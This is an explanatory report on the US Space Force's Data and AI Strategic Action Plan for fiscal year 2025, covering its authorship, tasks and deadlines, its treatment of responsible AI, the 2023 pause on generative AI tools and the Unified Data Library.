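# The Data and AI Strategic Action Plan for Fiscal Year 2025 in the US Department of the Air Force

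## Which document is the fiscal year 2025 plan, and who issued it?

The Department of the Air Force is one of the three military departments in the US Department of Defense, which official documents have called the Department of War since September 2025. It dates from 1947 and now contains two services, the US Air Force and the much smaller US Space Force. A civilian, the Secretary of the Air Force, oversees both. Each service has its own military chief and headquarters staff, which can write plans for that service alone.

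The Space Force published the "Data & Artificial Intelligence FY 2025 Strategic Action Plan" on 19 March 2025. The plan lists the Space Force's tasks for fiscal year 2025, the US government's budget year from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. It does not cover the Air Force. The public record contains no equivalent plan for the whole Department of the Air Force for that year, although the department's data and AI office intended to write one for each of the next two years.

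### The published plan

The U.S. Space Force's *Data & Artificial Intelligence FY 2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025) has eleven numbered pages, most of them tables. The tables sort tasks into four lines of effort (a military term for groups of work that serve one purpose): governance, culture, technology adoption, and partnerships. The name of Colonel Nathan L. Iven, acting deputy chief of space operations for cyber and data, appears under the introduction. The person in that post runs SF/S6, the Space Force headquarters staff for cyber and data.

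The task tables confirm that this is the Space Force's plan. Nearly all the tasks belong to SF/S6, other Space Force staffs or the field commands, which are the service's main subordinate commands. One task belongs to the Department of the Air Force's space acquisition office, and none belong to the department's Chief Data and AI Office.

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force publishes 2025 Data, AI strategic action plan* (2025) names the Space Force as the plan's publisher and quotes only Iven. A reader might still credit the plan to the department because the announcement carries the byline of Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs, the department's press office. The same office announced the Space Force's plan for fiscal year 2024 in the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force publishes Data, AI strategic action plan* (2024). Iven spoke for that plan too, under a different title, acting chief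 technology and innovation officer. Another possible source of confusion is that the department later used the words "Data and AI Strategic Action Plan" for its own documents.

Iven's one-page introduction gives the reasons for the plan. It begins with the priorities of the Secretary of Defense, which were to restore the "warrior ethos", rebuild the military and reestablish deterrence. The U.S. Space Force then described China as expanding rapidly in space and using AI there for surveillance and offensive capabilities. It described Russia as advancing in electronic warfare and in counter-space technology, which is used to disrupt or destroy satellites. Iven writes that superiority over China and Russia will depend on how well the service joins its data and AI work with that of other agencies, allies and companies.

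The remaining reason was to stress AI literacy among the Space Force's members, whom it calls Guardians, so that they could use AI tools on operational problems. The service had already recognized that Guardians needed "digital fluency", and it cited "the latest national guidance" for the new emphasis on AI literacy.

Iven gave little support for any of this, offering no figures or incidents for the two threats and not identifying the national guidance. The Secretary's three priorities are stock phrases of the period and appear almost unchanged in the department's AI strategy a year later. The points about partners and AI literacy had more effect on the plan's contents, since partnerships have their own line of effort and training takes up much of another.

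### Who answers for data and AI

The Pentagon, the department and the Space Force each have an official responsible for data and AI. Their titles are so similar that officials and the trade press use the abbreviation CDAO for all three.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which serves the entire Department of Defense, wrote the 2023 data, analytics and AI strategy that the military departments follow. When the Space Force plan came out, the office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. On 14 August 2025, about six weeks before the fiscal year ended, the deputy secretary placed its chief under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) presented the move as a way to speed up AI adoption. Some analysts feared that the work would get less attention as a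 result, but Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let the office move faster. Cameron Stanley has since become its chief, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

One level down, the Chief Data and AI Office of the Department of the Air Force makes policy for both the Air Force and the Space Force. Susan Davenport became its head in October 2024, three weeks into fiscal year 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force names Susan Davenport as new chief data and AI officer* (2024), Davenport's duties were to write and carry out strategies for data management, analytics and digital transformation, and to promote the ethical use of AI. Under the department's AI strategy (Department of the Air Force, 2026), the office also gathers the two services'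 shared requirements for AI infrastructure and guides them through budgeting and acquisition.

Davenport's office is part of the department's chief information officer organization, whose website lists Davenport among Department of the Air Force leaders. Ashley Devoto was named chief information officer in June 2026, with a portfolio that includes AI and data, according to *Ashley Devoto Named Air Force CIO* (Edwards, 2026).

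Within the Space Force, the responsible staff is SF/S6. Its chief sets strategy, policy and standards for cyber forces and leads the service's work on information technology, data and AI, according to *Charleen D. Laughlin*, the U.S. Space Force's official biography of the current chief. Laughlin took over in late June 2025, with a quarter of the plan's fiscal year left. The post was fairly new as a separate job. Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt had been responsible for operations, nuclear matters and cyber together, and explained in MeriTalk's *Space Force Names Laughlin Cyber Data Ops Chief* that the service had decided the year before to look into splitting them.

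SF/S6 also includes the Space Force's data and AI officer, who was Chandra Donelson when the plan appeared. From April to October 2024, Donelson held both that job and the post of acting chief data and AI officer for the whole department. Donelson has since announced plans to leave the Space Force post, according to ExecutiveGov's *Chandra Donelson to Step Down as Space Force CDAO*. The service advertised the post publicly for one week in April 2026 under the staff code S6D, according to FederalGovernmentJobs.us' *USSF Data & AI Officer, S6D Job in Pentagon, Arlington, VA* (2026).

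### Was there a plan for the whole department?

The best evidence is a list of objectives kept by the department's chief information officer, as it stood on 11 February 2025, five weeks before the Space Force published its plan. The last of its six lines of effort is data and AI, with Davenport as its "champion". Under that heading, the Department of the Air Force (2025) committed to publishing a Data and AI Strategic Action Plan for fiscal year 2026 and another for fiscal year 2027. The two entries are identical except for the year, and there is no entry for a fiscal year 2025 plan.

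The list may omit a 2025 plan because the department never wrote one, or because it had finished one before February and the list covers only work still to do. The rest of the list makes the first explanation more likely. Its opening item on data and AI is to "establish a clear vision, mission and goals" for the field, and both later plans were to follow from that vision and those goals. An office that had yet to do this in February 2025 had probably not issued a detailed plan for a year that began the previous October. But this is an inference, and Davenport, who had been in the job for less than four months, may have been replacing goals that already existed.

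The other data and AI objectives are also foundational. The office was to work with the data and AI officers of both services to map the department's data and AI systems and publish a common reference architecture. It was to move AI project approvals into a single tracking system, with a dashboard for reporting on responsible AI and data compliance, and set up a center of excellence to advise on adoption and assess how new tools affect operations. These commitments apply across the department for roughly the same period as the Space Force plan, and are the closest public equivalent to a department program for 2025. However, they have no quarterly deadlines, and Davenport is the only person named as responsible for them.

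The public strategy page of the Department of the Air Force's chief information officer is weaker evidence. It lists the Pentagon's 2023 strategy, a few other federal documents on AI and the Space Force's plan for fiscal year 2024, but no department plan for any year. It also omits the Space Force's 2025 plan, which certainly exists, so the page is either old or incomplete and a document's absence from it proves little.

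A link at the foot of the page is labeled "AI Strategy (CAC Required)". Only people with a common access card (CAC), the identity card that military personnel, defense civilians and some contractors use to log in to government systems, can open it. The label suggests a strategy rather than an annual plan, but the link shows that the department has kept AI documents where the public cannot read them. The AI strategy that the department cleared for publication in April 2026 still has "not for public release" in its headers, left over from an internal draft. The department could also have an internal plan for fiscal year 2025 that the public cannot read.

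The Department of the Air Force's AI strategy lists the policies it aligns with, including the Pentagon's 2023 and 2026 strategies and the department's own data strategy. It does not list a 2025 action plan, and it refers to an implementation plan as still to come. The department most likely had no action plan of its own for 2025, though an unpublished one remains possible. Either way, the document of 19 March 2025 is the Space Force's.

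### "AI ready" by 2025

The department had an older goal of being "AI ready" by 2025 and "AI competitive" by 2027. Major General John Olson, then its chief data and AI officer, explained both terms in GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Targets AI Readiness for 2025, AI Competitiveness by 2027*. "AI ready" meant having a trained workforce, department-wide information technology and the basic infrastructure that AI needs, while "AI competitive" meant having technological superiority and a strategic advantage for combat forces on the battlefield.

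Eileen Vidrine held the post from January 2023 to March 2024. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force AI Leader Eileen Vidrine is ‘Laser-Focused’ on Fueling Innovation*, she described readiness as giving the workforce infrastructure, training and responsible AI policies so that units could build tools for their own problems. The goal drew on the report of the congressionally mandated National Security Commission on AI, which had recommended a common digital infrastructure, faster acquisition and oversight, and digital education for troops.

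Vidrine's office had opened an innovation lab at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland, where any airman or Guardian could use the equipment, and had completed more than 100 use cases in areas such as maintenance, personnel and intelligence. It had also brought reservists and National Guard members back to active duty for up to twelve months to coach military coders.

Neither Olson nor Vidrine gave a numerical measure of readiness in these accounts, such as the share of staff trained or data made usable, so there is no obvious way to tell whether the department achieved it. In October 2024 DefenseScoop still listed both goals among Davenport's responsibilities. Four months later the chief information officer's objectives contained neither phrase, and the Space Force plan does not use them either. The plan covers many of the same areas, especially training, but apart from the shared year, nothing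 in it connects its tasks to the department's 2025 goal.

### An action plan and a strategy

Officials use "strategy" and "strategic action plan" loosely. The department's February 2025 objectives describe future action plans both as an outline of its "strategic approach" and as a roadmap for particular initiatives. In practice, the two kinds of document differ considerably, which affects what anyone can check afterwards.

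A strategy sets a direction and gives the reasons for it. The department wrote that its 2026 AI strategy covers the "what" and "why" of adopting AI and leaves the how to the implementation plan. The Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a data strategy alongside it. Both came from Davenport's office and were announced in the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*.

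An annual action plan divides a year's work into tasks that follow an already established direction. In the Space Force plan, each task, or "activity", has a number, a deliverable (the product or event that counts as finishing it), a quarter in which it is due, and an organization that must do it.

Training shows the contrast. The department's AI strategy commits it to a baseline of AI literacy for all personnel, through standard courses and certification, but sets no date. The much smaller Activity 2.2.2 of the Space Force plan gives Space Training and Readiness Command, the field command for training, until the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2025 to put data and AI literacy into at least two of the service's professional military education courses. Two courses would not make the whole service literate in AI, but anyone with access to the course lists could check by October 2025 whether the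 command had done it.

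## What does the plan require, and how are its targets set?

The plan has four lines of effort, each with three objectives, and lists 34 activities under those objectives. SF/S6 is responsible for 20 of the activities, alone or with another organization. Most activities prepare for the use of AI by appointing officials, holding meetings, writing courses and standards, or connecting data sources.

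### Governance

The first line of effort has eleven activities, more than any other. Inside Defense described its main purpose as creating "the bureaucracy" to manage the service's data and AI.

The plan puts a service-wide data and AI board at the top. SF/S6 had to publish the board's charter in the first quarter of the fiscal year, and three working groups were to follow in the second. One would handle data and AI stewardship, another AI innovation and adoption, and the third data standards for the service's operational testing and training systems.

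The plan calls for a similar structure in the field commands, with data and AI officers in place by the second quarter and the commands' own governance bodies set up by the fourth. The field commands run the satellites, contracts and classrooms, so the board's decisions would probably have had little effect without local officers and bodies.

SF/S6 was also to publish a memo and guidebook in the third quarter on who is responsible for data and AI at each stage of their life cycle, and to hold an off-site governance meeting. In the fourth quarter, it was to write a policy on digital infrastructure and data storage with the intelligence staff, SF/S2, and to set standards with Space Training and Readiness Command for bringing outside data and models into the testing and training systems.

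Three fourth-quarter tasks applied to every organization in the service. The first was to develop the plan for fiscal year 2026, which, if finished on time, would have been ready before that year began. By contrast, the fiscal year 2024 plan came out on 14 May 2024, more than seven months into the fiscal year, and the 2025 plan came out more than five months into its year.

The second was an assessment of the service's "maturity" in data and AI, covering how developed its capabilities were, where the gaps lay and how to close them. The plan gives no scale or method for the assessment. The assessment was due in the same quarter as the 2026 plan, which left little time to use the results in writing that plan.

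The third was to record all AI uses and capabilities in CLARA, the AI use case register. The department's chief information officer launched CLARA in August 2024 as a central record of AI projects, their progress and opportunities to collaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force releases new tool to track development, spending on AI efforts* (2024). Officials also wanted to use it to monitor spending and find duplicate projects. Venice Goodwine, then the chief information officer, said Congress required an inventory showing how much the department spent on AI, according to Federal News Network. She also wanted to track how much working time AI saved airmen and Guardians.

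The plan requires "all" uses to be registered but does not estimate how many there were, so an outsider who saw the register could not tell whether it was complete.

### Culture and literacy

Seven of the eight activities in the second line of effort were due in the fourth quarter. Space Training and Readiness Command alone was responsible for the literacy modules, which were meant for Guardians "at all levels".

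SF/S6 was responsible for the other seven activities, most of them shared. It and the personnel staff, SF/S1, were to write a playbook for finding AI expertise in the service and spreading AI literacy. It was also to join Space Training and Readiness Command in running AI boot camps and an innovation challenge in which Guardians would apply AI to the service's problems. The partner for the boot camps was the National Security Innovation Network, a Pentagon program that connects the military with universities and start-ups.

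The remaining activities, meant to raise awareness, were a day of demonstrations in the third quarter, a series of explainer videos, a speaker series called "Wisdom" and a twice-yearly periodical called "Momentum".

None of these activities has a target for how many Guardians should take part or what they should be able to do afterwards. Becker's *1ROPS and the Generative AI Challenge* reports that the service's first Generative AI Challenge, an eight-week course combined with a contest, had more than 350 participants and eleven learning sessions. Attendance, at least, would have been easy to count, and the plan could have used that figure to set a target for the boot camps or the new challenge.

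### From "reoptimize" to "rapidly adopt"

Only the third line of effort changed noticeably in purpose from the previous year. The 2024 plan had the same four areas of work, with almost the same headings for governance, culture and partnerships. Its third heading, as the U.S. Space Force announced it, began with "Reoptimize", which became "Rapidly adopt" in 2025. The service's announcements in both years also list qualities that data should have, such as being visible, accessible and secure, and the 2025 list adds "rapidly adopted".

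MeriTalk read the new wording as a shift in focus meant to bring these technologies into operations faster, but the nine activities under the heading only partly support that reading. Five concern the Unified Data Library, the service's shared store of data about objects in space. None of the nine requires the Space Force to start using a particular AI system.

Two of the other four activities involve learning what is available. Space Systems Command, the field command for acquisition, was to consult experts through its Commercial Space Office and a laboratory for space domain awareness (detecting, tracking and identifying objects in orbit). With SF/S6 and SF/S2, it was also to identify commercial datasets that could improve this work. A third supports a personnel data system that SF/S1 was developing.

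The fourth is the most directly connected to current AI. Space Systems Command had until the fourth quarter to identify a standardized benchmark for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and this one was to focus on "mission-critical tasks" in space operations. General tests of language or mathematics would not show whether a model could handle such work. The activity only requires the command to identify a benchmark, although MeriTalk wrote that the service aimed to "establish" benchmarks. The command does not have to test any models or decide what score would be good enough for operational use.

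When the 2024 plan came out, Iven described it as a set of initial actions to establish processes, build capacity and align existing work. Much of the 2025 plan fits that description too, including parts of its line of effort on rapid adoption.

### Partnerships

The fourth line of effort has six activities. In the second quarter, SF/S6 and Space Systems Command were to hold a symposium on AI in space with the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates US spy satellites. The other five were due in the fourth quarter. SF/S6 was to explain the service's data and AI strategy to government, companies and universities, and to keep helping other organizations carry out the national policy on space traffic management. The service's science, technology and research organization was to continue its work on emerging topics.

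The last two activities concern data sharing. One is a new connection to the Unified Data Library, and the other is an agreement to improve sharing with the rest of the Department of Defense, intelligence agencies and allies. SF/S6, SF/S2 and Space Systems Command shared responsibility for the agreement. Its deliverable, a completed interagency service agreement, is more definite than most in the plan, but the plan does not name the agencies that would sign.

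### Deadlines and deliverables

The table shows when the activities were due. Its last column counts those whose only deliverable is the word "Completion".

| Line of effort | Activities | Due Q1 | Due Q2 | Due Q3 | Due Q4 | "Completion" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Culture and literacy | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Rapid adoption | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
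| Partnerships | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 19 |

The plan came out eleven weeks after the first quarter ended on 31 December 2024, so the deadlines for that quarter's three activities had already passed. These were the board's charter and two steps for the Unified Data Library. Four more activities were due by 31 March 2025, twelve days after publication. SF/S6 may have set these dates in an earlier internal draft and finished some of the work before publishing, but the plan does not mark any activity as done.

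Twenty-four activities, or about seven in ten, were due in the fourth quarter, and only three were due in the third. Leaders would have had little warning from the quarterly dates that work was running late, because the deadline for most tasks was the end of the fiscal year.

Most of the 19 entries that list only "Completion" are for single events or products, such as holding the symposium or writing the 2026 plan, so it would be fairly clear whether they had been done. Completion is harder to judge for activities such as broadening the service's "understanding of AI and space technologies" or continuing a collaboration.

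Two other entries lack specific targets. For the task of explaining the service's strategy to outside partners, the deliverable is "# of partners engaged", with no number, so SF/S6 could have reported any result without missing a target. Inside Defense correctly reported that every activity was due by the end of fiscal year 2025. The personnel data system is due in the fourth quarter, but its entry leaves the detailed deliverables to "a subsequent plan".

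Two activities with the same deadline show how much the entries vary:

| | Activity 1.1.4 | Activity 4.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Establish data and AI governance bodies in the field commands | Continue research into emerging topics, such as space domain awareness and AI-driven anomaly detection |
| Deliverable | A charter, quarterly meeting reports and documented priority goals | "Completion" |
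| Responsible | Field commands | Space Force Science, Technology and Research |
| Due | Fourth quarter | Fourth quarter |

An inspector could check Activity 1.1.4 by asking each field command for the three kinds of document. Activity 4.2.2 has no comparable check. The research was already under way, the list of topics ends in "and etc.", and the plan does not call for a report, prototype or experiment, so almost any amount of research would count.

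Even the better entry requires goals for "calendar years FY25 and FY26", which confuses calendar years with fiscal years. A governance body set up in the last quarter could produce only one quarterly report by the deadline. The documents would show that the body existed and met, but not whether its decisions improved anything.

This last weakness recurs throughout the plan, which measures what organizations produce but almost never what changes as a result. One objective is to reduce the time between collecting data and reaching a usable finding, but the plan gives neither the current time nor a target. Another is to deliver solutions with "clear, quantifiable mission value", but none of the five activities under that objective includes a measure of that value.

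This approach is defensible, since a service that is still appointing data and AI officers may lack the baseline figures needed for better targets, and SF/S6 may have kept more detailed measures internally. The maturity assessment could have supplied some of those baseline figures for later years. But for 2025, an outsider could at best check whether most of the tasks had been done, and would learn little about whether they had helped.

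### Responsible AI

The U.S. Space Force's plan has no line of effort, objective or activity devoted to responsible AI, and the term does not appear in it. Its only reference to ethics is the inclusion of "ethical considerations" among the topics for the symposium with the National Reconnaissance Office. The AI use case register and the language model benchmark are also relevant, because reviewers need to know which AI systems exist before they can examine them, and need evidence of how well they perform. However, the register appears under an objective about investment, and DefenseScoop's account of its launch describes no checks on safety or ethics.

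Pentagon rules applied to the Space Force anyway. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in both combat and noncombat use. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, had spent 15 months developing them. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* defines them as follows:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
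- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

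A few of the plan's activities could have helped with these principles. The memo on roles relates to responsibility, the register to traceability and the benchmark to reliability. No activity deals with bias or the ability to turn a system off.

The Department of Defense's later *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* required all the department's components, including the military departments, to keep their AI capabilities in line with the principles and to ensure that their own policies supported responsible AI. The Department of the Air Force includes this document on its chief information officer's public strategy page. A Space Force organization could complete every activity in the 2025 plan and still break Department of Defense policy if its AI systems did not follow the principles.

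SF/S6 may have left responsible AI out because officials above it were already dealing with it. In February 2025 the Department of the Air Force assigned the planned dashboard for reporting on responsible AI to its own data and AI office, not to the services. The department also lists guidance on particular uses of AI, including a March 2024 guidebook on buying AI, which covers testing and legal questions, and a guide to writing instructions for language models. The second guide is for noncombat work and is not meant to support real-time decisions in military operations. Both require a common access card, so the public can see only short descriptions. Leaving responsible AI to the department would have avoided duplication, but it meant no Space Force organization had a deadline in the plan for showing that it followed the principles.

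The Pentagon changed its approach to responsible AI after the plan's fiscal year had ended. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy rejected "utopian idealism" and barred models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers. The strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

### The 2023 pause on generative AI

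The Space Force had set stricter limits of its own almost 18 months before it published the plan. On 29 September 2023 Lisa Costa, then its chief technology and innovation officer, told Guardians to stop using government data in web-based generative AI tools. Her memo, described by Stars and Stripes (2023), also prohibited the tools on government systems without specific approval. Costa expected the technology to "revolutionize our workforce", but had concerns about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules. *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, a news agency report published by KSL, quoted another reason from the memo, "data aggregation risks". Aggregation is a risk because harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined.

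The order affected about 500 Guardians who used Ask Sage, a commercial platform that gives government users access to several language models. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the first chief software officer for the Air Force and Space Force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, Chaillan argued that the platform met the government's security requirements and had no reported incidents. He also warned that a ban would drive people to use AI on personal devices, where the service had less control.

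Chaillan's warning about personal devices was reasonable, even though he had a commercial interest in the outcome. His claim about security is weaker, because a Pentagon spokesperson had said in July that the services could temporarily authorize Ask Sage for unclassified information that was releasable to the public. The company was still seeking approval to handle controlled information, which cannot be released to the public. By Chaillan's count, 6,500 people in the Air Force continued to use the platform, so the Air Force and Space Force were treating the same product differently.

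Costa planned to issue new guidance within about 30 days. The clearest change came in June 2024, when Guardians got an approved alternative. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* describes an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network, open to service members, civilian employees and contractors with common access cards. Users could write letters, background papers and computer code with it, and their feedback would help the department write policy and decide what to buy. The Space Force also began to promote generative AI through the challenge Becker described.

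By 26 February 2025, three weeks before the plan came out, Seth Whitworth, a senior SF/S6 official, was speaking of the pause as past. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops* that the service had worked with the department and the Pentagon to "re-establish some of those guidelines". The public record contains no order ending the pause, but the service may not have needed one because the 2023 memo had always allowed tools with specific approval.

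Guardians were mostly using chatbots for office work such as performance reviews and reports. Whitworth also wanted AI to help one operator control several satellites, because the service would soon have too many satellites to assign a Guardian to each. But officials were still working out which satellite operations they could automate and how much they could trust the technology.

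## What does the plan do about the Unified Data Library?

Six of the plan's 34 activities concern the Unified Data Library. According to a spokesperson, the service had completed the acquisition steps in three of them months before it published the plan. The other three were to bring in more sensor data and connect the library to other systems by the end of September 2025. Space Systems Command signed a contract for one of these, but the public record does not show that the service finished any of them.

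### What the library is and how it began

The library is a cloud-based repository for data from US military sensors, companies, universities and allied governments. Users can search it by hand or connect their own software to it. The companies that upload data decide who may see it, and some charge for access. Government buyers can purchase licenses through an online marketplace, now called the Global Data Marketplace, and receive the data through the library.

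Commercial data is useful partly because the government's ground sensors are unevenly spread around the world, according to *National Security Space* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Joint Commercial Operations Cell, the Space Force's main buyer of such data, has used commercial observations to improve its monitoring of the southern hemisphere.

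The library began in 2018 as a $150,000 research project, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force to Modernize Unified Data Library in FY 2024*. Breaking Defense's *Space Force unveils multi-front push to fix its Unified Data Library* dates it to a 2019 contract with Bluestaq, a start-up, but that contract paid for continued development. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, awarded the contract without competition under a program for small businesses. The program's third phase is for commercializing technology from earlier phases, and the law sets no limit on the value of an award.

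GovConWire's *Bluestaq Receives $280M Contract Modification to Further Develop Space Force Data Management* reports that Bluestaq's 2019 award was worth $37 million and a later two-year expansion was worth $280 million. The contract's ceiling has since risen to $649 million, although that figure also covers the marketplace.

### Why the data did not reach operators

In January 2021 the Chief of Space Operations, the Space Force's military head, declared the library the single source of data for the service's operational systems. Two years later, GAO's *Space Situational Awareness* (2023) found that staff in the 18th and 19th Space Defense Squadrons, which track objects in orbit and assess possible collisions, were not using it in their daily work.

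Others did use the library. GAO reported that in November 2022 it had more than 4,500 users and held data on over 25,000 objects. The main difficulty was that the squadrons' systems, including the 1980s-era Space Defense Operations Center (SPADOC), had been built to run without sharing data or connecting to a network.

Operators in the 19th squadron had to search the library by hand and received no notice when new data arrived. They had to pass anything useful through two formatting programs and another interface before their own systems could take it in, which took several minutes each time. The library did let users set up alerts and automatic connections, as Bluestaq's representatives said, but the squadrons' systems were not configured to take in commercial data automatically.

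Officials also complained that the library had no single data standard and that some commercial data arrived too late to be useful. Bluestaq defended accepting many formats, since the data came from many sources. The Space Force blamed some of the delays on old communication links and slow processing at sensor sites, which improving the library alone would not have fixed.

It was also unclear how much the squadrons were missing. In 2022 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory assessed data from 18 companies and found no significant benefit to the government. It cited limited rights to use the data, inconsistent formats and unreliable availability. Space Force officials objected that the laboratory could test only data the service had already bought. A 2019 study had found one company's data suitable for military operations, but that company wrote the final report.

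### The acquisition chief's reply to Congress

GAO recommended that the Space Force plan how its programs would use the library. Congress then used the fiscal year 2024 defense policy act to require an integration plan. Frank Calvelli, the department's acquisition chief for space, replied in a June 2024 report, which Breaking Defense's *Calvelli details plans to better ‘integrate’ Unified Data Library into Space Force* describes.

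Calvelli wrote that the service was turning the library from a prototype into a program of record (a formally approved acquisition program) and drafting a statement of what it needed from the library. It was also finalizing a procedure for connecting new organizations, which included checking each one for problems such as incompatible software. The operators' new system, the Advanced Tracking and Launch Analysis System (ATLAS), was intended to replace SPADOC and would draw data from the library through Warp Core, a data management tool made by Palantir.

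The report also said that up to 70 applications were taking more than 200 million records from the library each day. These figures show that other programs relied on it heavily, but not whether the two squadrons had started using it. Breaking Defense still described the lack of a direct connection to the systems that predict collisions as a key shortfall.

GAO marked its recommendation as implemented based on Calvelli's report. GAO had asked for a plan and received one, so this does not mean the squadrons' systems were connected. The Space Force requested $35 million for the library's research and development in fiscal year 2025, down from $187.4 million the year before.

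### The plan's six activities

The U.S. Space Force set these tasks for the library:

| Activity | Task | Deliverable | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1 | Register the library in the software acquisition pathway | "Completion" | Space Systems Command | Q1 |
| 3.3.1 | Turn the prototype into a program of record | Signed acquisition decision memorandum | Department's space acquisition office | Q1 |
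| 3.1.2 | Define what the service needs from the library | Signed capability needs statement | SF/S6 and Space Systems Command | Q2 |
| 3.3.2 | Add data from critical sensors | "Completion" | Space Systems Command and SF/S2 | Q4 |
| 3.3.4 | Increase data sharing | Integration into the Space Operations Squadrons' orbital analysis suite and "other high value assets" | Space Operations Command | Q4 |
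| 4.3.1 | Set up a software gateway | "Completion" | Space Systems Command | Q4 |

The software acquisition pathway in Activity 3.1.1 is the Pentagon's faster route for buying software, meant to imitate commercial practice instead of using procedures designed for weapons and other hardware. A program starts in a planning phase, when officials work out what users need, how to build it and what it will cost. In the execution phase, developers build the software and release it in stages. Activity 3.1.1 also required Space Systems Command to report on the program's performance and support the cost estimate needed to enter the execution phase.

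Activity 3.3.1 is meant to make the library a program of record, which would give it an established place in the service's long-term acquisition plans. The responsible official uses the acquisition decision memorandum to approve a program's next step. The capability needs statement in Activity 3.1.2 broadly describes what users need the software to do. Lisa Costa, who ordered the 2023 pause on generative AI, had already spoken of 176 new requirements for an "enhanced" library, according to Defense Daily.

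### What was new and what was already done

A Space Force spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *New Space Force plan charts path for enhanced Unified Data Library* that the library entered the planning phase on 13 November 2024 and that this step completed its transition to a program of record. The service's chief strategy and resourcing officer signed the needs statement on 18 December. The Space Force therefore met both first-quarter deadlines and completed the needs statement more than three months early.

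All this happened at least three months before the plan came out. Calvelli's report had also mentioned the needs statement and the program of record, so the plan partly repeated what the service had told Congress in 2024. It was still reasonable to include them in a plan for the whole fiscal year. DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense updated their articles the day after publication to add the spokesperson's information.

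These steps also did less for operators than the term "program of record" may suggest, because the library had only entered the planning phase. A software program can take years to reach the next phase, execution. The Space Force's command and control program, which includes ATLAS, began in 2019 and was expected to enter execution in December 2022. *Space Command and Control System* (2024), the fiscal year 2024 report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), moved that date to late 2024 at the earliest. The spokesperson did not say whether the library's cost estimate for the execution phase was complete.

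The new sensor data in Activity 3.3.2 was for the National Space Intelligence Center to analyze, so it would not necessarily have helped the squadrons that track objects. In the plan, "SDA sensors" means space domain awareness sensors, though Breaking Defense took it to mean those of the Space Development Agency. The service had connected its first military sensor, the Space Fence radar, directly to the library in April 2022. The plan does not specify which sensors should follow or how many, so it is hard to tell how much new work the activity required.

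Activity 3.3.4 comes closest to addressing GAO's criticism, and Breaking Defense called it the most critical of the library tasks. But it names the Space Operations Squadrons, which mostly operate satellites, while GAO's finding was about the Space Defense Squadrons. The activity's "other high value assets" could include the tracking systems, but the plan does not mention ATLAS or SPADOC. Space Operations Command could arguably have completed the activity without changing how the 18th and 19th squadrons worked.

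Activity 4.3.1, the gateway, is the only one of the three later tasks with clear public evidence of progress. The gateway uses application programming interfaces, agreed ways for one program to request data from another. Many of the service's older systems send messages in formats that modern interfaces cannot read, and the gateway translates them automatically in real time. On 16 April 2025, four weeks after the plan came out, Space Systems Command awarded Raft, a defense technology company, a $2.9 million contract to develop the gateway. Space Systems Command's *API Gateway to Boost USSF Space Superiority Through Enhanced Data Access* (2025) explicitly links the award to the plan.

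But this work had also begun earlier. Raft's press release, which Space Insider published as *Raft Awarded Second Phase Contract for Space Force API Gateway Program*, describes the contract as the project's second phase. The company says its first-phase system could process more than 1.45 billion messages a day with an average delay of 9 milliseconds. Even if the figures are right, they measure the gateway's performance and do not show which operational systems were using it.

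### Do operators use the library now?

The squadrons' systems have changed since GAO's 2023 report. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted ATLAS for operations after a trial of nearly a year. Shannon Pallone, who is in charge of buying it, said in Breaking Defense's *Space Force declares ATLAS space domain awareness software ‘operational’* (2025) that operators were using it as their primary system for producing the catalog of space objects. The 18th Space Defense Squadron is among its users, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ATLAS*.

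This removed part of the original obstacle, because Calvelli had said ATLAS would take data from the library, but the public record does not confirm that it does. The squadrons also had not fully stopped using the old system, SPADOC. In March 2026 the Pentagon's testing office reported that the version of ATLAS tested before acceptance lacked the minimum capability needed to retire SPADOC. A Space Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service planned to retire SPADOC that year (*Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*).

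GAO's August 2026 report shows that some operational units get commercial data through the library. The Space Force bought $123.9 million of data and services on the marketplace between January 2023 and September 2025, and the Joint Commercial Operations Cell accounted for $76.8 million of that. The buyers included the 19th Space Defense Squadron.

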